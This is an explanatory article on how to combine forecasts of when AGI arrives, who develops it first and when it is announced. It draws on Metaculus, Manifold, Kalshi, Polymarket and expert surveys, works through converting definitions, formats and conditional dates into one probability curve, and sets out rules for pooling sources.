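# Combining linked forecasts of when AGI arrives, who develops it first and when it is released

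## The questions, platforms and surveys being combined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do intellectual work about as widely and as well as a person can. People have tried for years to estimate when such a system will exist, and many of their estimates are now on public websites. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who wants to contribute. On prediction markets such as Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade on the outcome. Researchers also survey experts and the public. Some questions concern when AGI will arrive, others which organisation will develop it first, and others when a company will announce it or offer it to the public.

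A consensus estimate combines several forecasts into a single figure or curve. The term can mislead, because the forecasters may disagree sharply. They also answer overlapping questions, read the same news and use different definitions of AGI.

Definitions of AGI differ so much that people disagree about whether it has already arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations by Huang. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that test. A ten-point list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within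 hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI has plainly not arrived by a standard of that kind. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agrees with Huang, according to TechSpot.

Nobody could score a forecast of "AGI" in the middle of that quarrel, so forecasting questions come with resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling them. Kalshi's rule for a contract on AGI at any company is strict. As given in *When will any company achieve AGI?* by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contract, the rule requires an official announcement in which a company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. On a plain reading, Huang's post would not count either, because he was praising another company's model.

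### Reading a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0% to 100%. For example, the forecast for Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* stood at 1% at the end of October 2025, and the question resolved No. That outcome is weak evidence of skill, since it fits a forecast of 20% nearly as well. A proper check requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply, so about 15 in every 100 events they give a 15% chance should happen.

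A forecaster answers a question about a date by spreading probability over the calendar. The running total is the cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. In a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from 31 August 2025, the combined curve for 1,674 participants reached 25% on 9 January 2026 (the lower quartile), 50% on 19 April 2027 (the median) and 75% on 5 June 2030 (the upper quartile). Arrival is as likely before the median as after it, and half of the probability lies between the two quartiles. The median was fifteen months after the lower quartile, but the upper quartile was more than three years after the median, and 2.3% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200.

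That long tail pulls the average far from the median. Manifold hosts a copy of Metaculus's harder question, on "general AI", with the same criteria. In April 2026 Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an expected value (a probability-weighted average) of about 2036.4. In June the median on Metaculus was December 2032. Some of the gap may reflect real disagreement, since only 23 people had traded on Manifold, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, but a single probability distribution could have both that average and that median.

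Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If it sells for 15 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 25% expects to gain 10 cents on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 15% sell, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the market's probability, so a balance at 15 cents implies 15%.

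A contract's price is a rougher estimate of probability than it looks. A trader who buys a contract that settles in 2031 may tie up money for years and will want to be paid for that. When the price is close to 0 or 100 cents, traders also make little profit by correcting an error. Struct, a site that displays market trades, shows that about 1,000 people traded a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025, for a volume of $358,000. Late trades went through at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No, so someone who bought No at that price and was right would make a tenth of a cent per share.

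Contracts with different deadlines give points on a cumulative probability curve. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% on 9 May 2026, and its *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had stood at 29% three weeks earlier. The two markets share a definition of AGI, so the 14-point difference is roughly the probability that traders gave to AGI arriving in 2028. The estimate is rough because the readings are from different days and the two markets may have different traders.

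Forecasters need not agree to produce any of these figures. If three of five forecasters expect AGI in 2028 and two expect it in 2060, their median is 2028. If one of the three switches to 2060, the median becomes 2060, although the other four have not changed their forecasts. Real opinion can be nearly as split. The background text to Metaculus's question on weakly general AI cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put even odds on "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put the even-odds date at 2100 or later.

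Quartiles also don't show whether a wide spread reflects individual uncertainty or disagreement between forecasters. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast distribution for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from November 2027 to December 2041. That fourteen-year range could come from forecasters who were each that uncertain, or from confident forecasters who disagreed with each other.

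### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation whose main forecasting community is open to anyone. It also selects Pro Forecasters and runs tournaments for bots, with $175,000 in annual prizes (Metaculus, 2026). An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026 and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*; the human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points.

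Such rewards depend on questions that resolve soon. The weakly general AI question opened in January 2020 and is due to close in 2200. Someone who answered it in the first week has not yet been scored. People answer questions like this out of interest or to put a view on record, and they have little to lose by leaving an old forecast in place.

Manifold users bet play money, although the site has also offered sweepstakes whose winnings could be withdrawn as cash. In the notes to *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, a figure that can only be based on markets that have already resolved. Many of its AGI markets are small, and small markets on the same site can disagree. Around the end of 2025, The Information found two Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. A third,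 *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which had 60 traders, had OpenAI and Microsoft ahead on 24 November 2025.

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two biggest prediction markets. Their users risk real money, which gives them a stronger incentive, but most of that money is bet on subjects other than AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in early 2026. AI systems also trade on these markets. For example, the forecasting start-up FutureSearch has run a portfolio on Kalshi that began at $100,000, betting wherever its AI's forecasts indicated that the market was wrong.

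The people who know most about a coming announcement work at the company that will make it. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading on the any-company contract, and The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on what they know. Astral Codex Ten argues, by contrast, that insider trading should make the price more accurate, though it harms other traders. That argument is hard to fault for someone who only wants to read the probability. An effective ban leaves the price to outsiders, who are guessing what OpenAI will decide.

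In a survey, researchers choose whom to ask, which lets them compare groups. Halperin and his colleagues, for example, asked people ranging from the general public to AI researchers about economic growth. Respondents usually have no stake in the outcome. The exact terms of a question matter a lot in any venue, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that markets and Metaculus offer few questions of general interest and that their resolution criteria constantly trip readers up.

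### The three families of question

The timing questions have by far the largest following. The two main ones on Metaculus cover "weakly general AI" and "general AI". The second has stricter criteria, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened that August, is the main question in the second family. Older yes-or-no questions cover the type of organisation instead of its name. One of these, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* by the user MaxR, is about universities. Both kinds of question overlap with Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* access to a model. That question stood at 67% in April 2026, with 88 traders.

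Most of the questions about announcements depend on what the company itself says. In Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, another listing of a Kalshi contract, the outcome is "verified from OpenAI". Public release has attracted much less attention. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* to everyone is an exception. It counts a system as accessible once people in at least three countries can use it. Its creator has marked it to resolve "N/A", which voids the bets, so its prices deserve little weight.

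| Family | Source | Wording | Latest value | Forecasters or traders | Date read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Metaculus | When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced? | Median 3 Sep 2027 (quartiles 23 Sep 2026 and 1 Nov 2029) | 1,800 | 26 Oct 2026 |
| Timing | Metaculus | When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced? | Median 8 Nov 2030 (quartiles 26 Mar 2028 and Oct 2036) | 1,900 | 26 Oct 2026 |
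| Timing | Manifold | Will we get AGI before 2028? | 15% | 305 | 9 May 2026 |
| Timing | Manifold | Will we get AGI before 2029? | 29% | 249 | 18 Apr 2026 |
| First developer | Metaculus | Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence? | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6%, other 10.5%, two further options 8.4% together | 78 | 7 Jun 2026 |
| First developer | Metaculus | Will the research group … developing the first AGI be part of a for-profit corporation? | 87% | 129 | 26 Oct 2026 |
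| First developer | Metaculus | The same, "part of a government project?" | 11% | 97 | 26 Oct 2026 |
| First developer | MaxR, on Metaculus | The same, "part of a university?" | 4% | 92 | Oct 2024 |
| First developer | Manifold | Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI? | OpenAI/Microsoft 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, xAI 10%, another company 10%, a government 9%, Meta 6%, academic or non-profit 0.7% | 60 | 24 Nov 2025 |
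| Announcement | Kalshi, via Solflare | When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | Before 2027: 15%; before 2028: 26%; before 2030: 44% | – | 3 Apr 2026 |
| Announcement | Kalshi, via Solflare | When will any company achieve AGI? | Before 2029: 64%; before 2030: 71%; before 2031: 73% | – | 8 Jun 2026 |
| Announcement | Polymarket, via Struct | OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025 | Yes at 0.1 cents; expired | 1,000 | Late trades |
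| Release | Manifold | What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone? | 50% that the announcement comes a year or more after training ends | – | Dec 2024 |

Other contracts followed Polymarket's expired one. The Information reported that, around the end of 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year.

The reading dates in the table's last column matter as much as the values, because the forecasts can change substantially within months. On 20 June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, and by 26 July it had moved to 23 August 2028. Over the next three months it moved almost a year earlier. The median for general AI moved further, from October 2032 in the July reading to November 2030 in the October reading. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the July and October readings,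 which may explain part of the shift, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

The Metaculus shares for the first developer date from June 2026, before Astra's release. In 2025, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, Anthropic's share had risen by about eight points, while the other two had barely changed. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, thinks Astra then put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Combining an arrival date forecast in October with OpenAI's June share therefore mixes forecasts made before and after the release.

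On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, even though that date had passed and the question was still open. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system meets the criteria and that the platform has not yet recognised this. Others may not have updated their forecasts for months. These explanations require different corrections, but the published quartiles are not enough to distinguish them.

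### How the questions depend on one another

Some of the events imply others. If AGI arrives before 2028, it has also arrived before 2029, so the probability for the later deadline must be at least as high. Likewise, an announcement by OpenAI before 2030 is also an announcement by some company before 2030. The Kalshi prices are consistent with this, at 44% for OpenAI and 71% for any company.

A company can announce AGI without meeting anyone else's definition, or build a system that meets several definitions without announcing it, so neither announcement nor arrival implies the other. That is probably why Kalshi traders put 64% on a company announcing AGI before 2029, when seven weeks earlier Manifold traders had put 29% on AGI itself arriving by the same deadline. Averaging the two figures would not give the probability of either event.

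Other events are mutually exclusive. Only one developer can be first, so the shares for Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and the rest must add up to 100%. The types of organisation may not be mutually exclusive, because a company's laboratory working inside a state-run project might count as both for-profit and governmental. In that case, the 87% and the 11% would overlap.

Which developer is first may also depend on when AGI arrives. An early arrival would seem to favour the laboratories that lead now, while a late one leaves time for a newcomer or a government to overtake them. If nobody has reached human-level AGI by 2030, Manifold's first-developer market resolves to whoever has made the most progress. OpenAI and Microsoft's 29% therefore combines their chance of getting there first with their chance of merely being in the lead when the market closes.

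All of these forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress. Metaculus users have listed factors that might move the date in the weakly general AI question, which a user named Anthony wrote and opened for forecasts in 2020. These include a war over Taiwan, delays in permits and grid connections, export controls on memory chips, and long-term contracts for computing power. Any of these would affect several laboratories at once, and therefore when AGI arrives, who develops it first and when it is announced. The same is true of news about what the models can do. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a history professor's report that GPT-6.2 Astra had identified the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. The site's editors filed the item under both Metaculus's date for weakly general AI and Huang's prediction that AI will pass every test by 2029.

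## Putting different definitions and question formats on one scale

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for "general AI" was three years and two months later than its median for "weakly general AI". The two questions are on the same website and have about the same number of forecasters, so the wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Before averaging forecasts, an analyst has to identify the event each one predicts, and then convert dates, percentages and quartiles into the same kind of curve.

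### What each question counts as AGI

Each Metaculus question requires a single system to pass four tests. For the weaker question, the system must pass a Turing test at the silver-medal standard of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

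Under the harder question, a system must pass the two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car from written instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the coding problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt. The car may be the hardest part, because a system that could do every desk job would still fail if it couldn't handle the pieces.

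The gap between the two medians also changes over time. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus showed medians of 17 October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for strong AGI, a gap of five years and eight months. By the following October, using that gap to convert weak-AGI dates into strong-AGI dates would have been wrong by two and a half years.

Manifold's yearly markets define AGI much more loosely, as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The definition includes no specific exam, cost limit or mention of robots.

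The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition based on jobs. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the post words the definition differently, requiring "top human performance" and setting no cost limit, so citations of the result should specify which wording they mean.

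The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists were also forecasting AGI indirectly, by predicting whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. Forecasts of other people's answers are easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised that post and a report after an error of this kind on another question.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses two definitions in its surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives both in full. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point,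 such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

| Question | Physical work | Cost limit | How anyone would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | None | Four tests |
| Metaculus, general AI | Assembling a model car | None | Four tests |
| Manifold, AGI before a given year | None | None | Judgement against a general description |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | None | Five times human labour | Majority of the panel |
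| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Cheaper than people | Survey question, never settled |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Survey question, never settled |

If meeting one definition guarantees meeting another, the easier one cannot be met later, and its cumulative probability must be at least as high at every date. HLMI is the hardest event in the table by this standard, because machines that beat people at every task would also satisfy Manifold's description and almost certainly pass the Metaculus tests. They would also meet FRI's bar once they were on sale and the panel agreed.

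Most of the other pairs of definitions don't nest as neatly. FRI's requires competence in every desk occupation but no robot, while Metaculus's harder question requires a robot but otherwise only exams and conversation, so either could be met first. Even the two Metaculus lists don't strictly nest, because a system could pass all four tests in the harder question and still be bad at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

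A forecaster can consistently give very different dates for when AI will be able to do knowledge-work jobs and when it will be doing them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 50% chance by 2034. He gave a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Someone comparing his 2034 date with an economist's date in the 2040s for adoption might report a disagreement where there was none.

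Groups do the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI, under another definition, only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, even though that deadline was ten years later.

Definitions cannot explain every gap, though. The latest AI Impacts survey has a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, while FRI's experts gave a median of 2050 for a standard that is easier in most respects, even assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If definitions explained the difference, FRI's date should be earlier. FRI's standard also requires a commercial product and a panel majority, which may account for some of the gap. The rest must come from who answered, when they answered and how the researchers asked the question.

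### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The fourth round's results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

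| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last column is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents have put FAOL at least half a century later than HLMI in all four rounds. In 2023 the gap was only ten years between the dates given a 10% chance, which were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

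Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the reason, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after respondents had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

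*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This requirement would explain a later date, but it contradicts the survey's instruction to think about feasibility. Some respondents may still have assumed that deployment was required.

Another part of the 2023 survey supports the earlier HLMI date. The researchers asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level while they had worked in it, then extrapolated that progress at a constant rate. The median time to human level was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each estimate covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median.

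An analyst can choose one of the two questions, report both, or merge them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) argues that they should be merged because they are framings of one question and readers will remember only one number anyway. Of 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave HLMI alone. He weights the two questions equally, and his merged curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

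His own footnote contains the best objection. If a change of wording moves the answer by decades, there may be no settled expert opinion to measure, and 2073 is then a midpoint between two unstable answers. For a consensus estimate, it seems safer to keep the two curves separate and run the calculation with each. If the results differ, the estimate should show readers both.

The format of the answer matters too. The survey team gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and supplied the probabilities. In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, the median responses for HLMI were:

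| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent supplies the years | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Respondent supplies the probability | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

At 20 years, one group's median was 50% and the other's was 30%. The gap is wider at 40 years, where a straight line between the first group's last two answers gives 77%, against 50% in the second group. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random to large groups, so a real difference of opinion is very unlikely to explain the gap. The curves they fitted reached 50% at 17 years for one group and 34 years for the other, and their headline date of 2047 combines the two.

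Manifold and Kalshi fix the deadline and let traders supply the probability, whereas FRI asked its panel for a year. If both groups responded to these formats as the surveyed AI researchers did, the difference in format alone would make the markets' dates later than FRI's. Traders may respond differently, since they can see the prices for neighbouring deadlines side by side and could lose money or reputation by ignoring them. Applying the survey's factor of two to market prices as a correction would therefore be a mistake.

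### From separate answers to one curve

Once the event is clear, most answers convert easily into points on a cumulative probability curve. Medians, quartiles and market prices with a deadline are already such points. A survey answer of "20 years" must be converted to a calendar date, counting from the day of the survey, so that answers from different rounds are comparable. Year labels also need a convention, because "by 2050" can mean by the beginning or the end of that year.

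The next step is to draw a curve through each source's points and read all the curves at the same dates. In October 2026, Metaculus's harder question had a lower quartile of 26 March 2028 and a median of 8 November 2030. The start of 2029 falls 281 days into the 957 days between them, or 29% of the way. A straight line between the two points therefore gives a probability of about 32% by the start of 2029, which is 25% plus 29% of the 25 points between the quartile and the median. That figure can be compared with Manifold's 29% for the same deadline, although the two sources still define AGI differently and were read six months apart.

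Using a straight line means assuming that AGI is equally likely to arrive on each day in the interval. Assuming instead that the daily chance of arrival is constant, given that AGI has not yet arrived, gives 33%. The choice of curve therefore hardly matters between known points.

The choice of curve matters a lot beyond the last known point. Metaculus's upper quartile for the same question was October 2036. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays constant at the rate implied by the median and upper quartile, the chance that it has still not arrived by the end of 2050 is about 5%. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, gives about 9% from the same two points, and both figures come from the assumed curves rather than from the forecasters.

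AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ), where t is the waiting time, k sets the shape and θ sets the time scale. The curve starts at zero, rises and has a long right tail, which is a reasonable shape for a waiting time. But because it has only two parameters, it can match two of the answers exactly but generally not all three.

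Some individual fits are bad. One respondent put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski attributes such errors to the fitting rule, which minimises squared errors in probability and so treats a miss of five points near 99% as no worse than one near 50%, even though the miss near 99% changes the odds far more. He estimates that the rule produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. When he replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the average across respondents barely changed. The gamma is therefore adequate for a combined estimate, but not for studying individual forecasters.

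However well it is fitted, the gamma curve also rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that HLMI never arrives. It makes a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI is impossible look like someone who expects it very late. The simplest fix is to multiply the whole curve by a ceiling, 80% in this case, so that it levels off there.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents for the years by which the probability of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They could answer "never" for any of the three. Answering "never" at 90% means the person thinks the probability will never reach 90%, not that the event is impossible.

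Dropping the "never" answers makes the group look more confident than it is. Suppose five people give 50% dates of 2035, 2045, 2060, never and never. The median is 2045 without the last two answers and 2060 with them, since "never" is later than any date. The five answers have no average.

The mean of forecast dates can be misleading even when everyone gives a number. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, the median 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, the median waiting time for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

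Some surveys don't yield probabilities. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% said it cannot be built. The first two add up to 46.6%, but that is a share of respondents, not a point on a cumulative probability curve. A respondent who chose "within two years" might be 40% sure or 95% sure, and the answer doesn't show which.

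### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

FRI's result needs one more conversion because its timing forecast is conditional. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated how likely it is that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median answer was 80%. The panel also estimated when this will happen if it does, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

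The 2050 date is easy to quote as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but it is a median only within the futures where AGI arrives this century. To get the overall probability by a given date, multiply the conditional probability by 80%:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

| Year | Conditional on AGI before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
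| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%, which is when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line puts the median in 2057. The curve seems to flatten over time, which would make the median slightly earlier, about 2056.

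The correction grows quickly as the probability of AGI before 2100 falls. At 60%, the median would be the year when the conditional curve reaches 83%, well after 2065. Below 50%, there would be no median this century. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and an unconditional median some years later.

The right figure to compare with Metaculus is 2057, because the Metaculus median already includes the probability forecasters put on dates after 2100. Using FRI's 2050 instead would make the two sources look about seven years closer than they are.

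The 2057 figure is still approximate, and interpolation is the smaller reason. The 80% is the median of one set of answers and the 2050 is the median of another, and different people may have supplied them. Multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Three invented experts are enough to show the problem:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
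|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The medians of the first two columns match FRI's, and their product is 40%, but the median overall probability is 25%. With other pairings, the product of the medians can be too low. If the three experts had instead paired 80% with 90%, 95% with 50%, and 50% with 30%, both medians would be unchanged, but the median overall probability would be 47.5%.

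The shortcut works well when ranking the experts from most to least confident in AGI also ranks them from soonest to latest expected arrival. That seems plausible for most of a panel, but we can't confirm it from the published medians. If we have the individual answers, we can avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers, building a curve for each expert, and then taking the median.

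The HLMI dates are also conditional, because respondents were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' headline question has no counterpart to FRI's 80%, so there is no probability to multiply by. A war or a long halt to research would mostly delay HLMI, so 2042 is somewhat too early as an unconditional date, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

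## Averaging forecasts within a platform and across sources

Most published AGI forecasts already combine many people's answers. Each source has its own method, which can matter as much as the rule an analyst later uses to combine the sources.

### How each source makes its own figure

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median of its users' current forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. It orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasts, about as many as it has for general AI, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight and the newest 200 carry about 91%. The result therefore mostly reflects the small share of users who forecast or updated most recently.

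For a date question, the platform uses the same weights to combine everyone's distributions into one, and takes the published median and quartiles from the result. Because the weights favor recent forecasts, old forecasts are less likely to explain why the lower quartile was a date that had already passed by October 2026, unless hardly anyone had updated recently.

A median can also move even if nobody has changed their mind. In an example on Metaculus' help page, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

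Until November 2024, the site ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted each user's forecasts and weighted them by track record. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for this aggregate and 0.108 for the ordinary community figure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

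On Manifold, traders buy from an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. In its simplest form, the market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The probability is the number of No shares divided by the total. A pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares therefore implies a probability of 50%, and the product is 10,000. Someone who bets 50 on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out Yes shares until the product is back to 10,000. That leaves 150 No and 66.7 Yes shares, so the probability rises to 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have raised the probability only to 52%.

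Kalshi and Polymarket use order books. Traders post prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when two orders match. If the best offer to buy Yes is 12 cents and the best offer to sell is 18 cents, the last trade might have been at either price. The midpoint of 15 cents is a reasonable estimate, but no one has agreed to trade at that price.

AI Impacts averages its respondents' fitted curves at each year and reports the year when the average reaches 50%, while FRI reports the median of its panelists' answers. The two methods could give different dates even with the same respondents.

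### Why prices for distant dates are hard to read

A market price can be wrong even when all the traders agree, because their money is locked up until the contract settles. Suppose a contract settles in five years, traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and everyone thinks the chance of AGI is 15%. A dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today, so a Yes share is worth 12.3 cents and a No share 69.9 cents. Buying No at 69.9 cents amounts to selling Yes at 30.1 cents. If the Yes price is anywhere between 12.3 and 30.1 cents, neither share is worth buying, so nobody has a reason to correct the price.

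Most of that range lies above 15 cents. For real contracts, the range can be skewed further upward, because a Yes share may pay out as soon as the event happens while a No share pays only at the deadline. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which narrows the range. Fees widen it, and a one-cent fee per share would add a cent at each end.

Thin trading makes market prices noisier. On Manifold, one modest bet can move a small market by many points, and on an order book a lone buyer may set the last price. Kalshi's June 2026 prices for an AGI announcement by any company may be an example. They were 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply that, if no company has announced AGI before the year begins, the chance of an announcement is 19% in 2029 but only 7% in 2030. It's hard to think of a reason for the drop, so it seems more likely to reflect sparse trading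 in the last contract than a considered forecast.

Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, which is called the favourite–longshot bias. Suppose a contract on AGI within a year sells for 3 cents when the true chance is 1%. A trader who buys No at 97 cents has an expected profit of 2 cents, or about 2% over the year. That may be less than a savings account pays, so traders have little reason to correct the price. The first points on a market's cumulative curve are therefore probably too high, and it is safer to treat a price of a few cents as an upper limit than as an estimate.

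### The rules for combining sources

Suppose n sources give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event by the same deadline, and the analyst assigns them weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages on the scale of odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The pooled odds are:

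P/(1 − P) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds. The third rule is the median, which lies halfway between the middle two probabilities when the number of sources is even.

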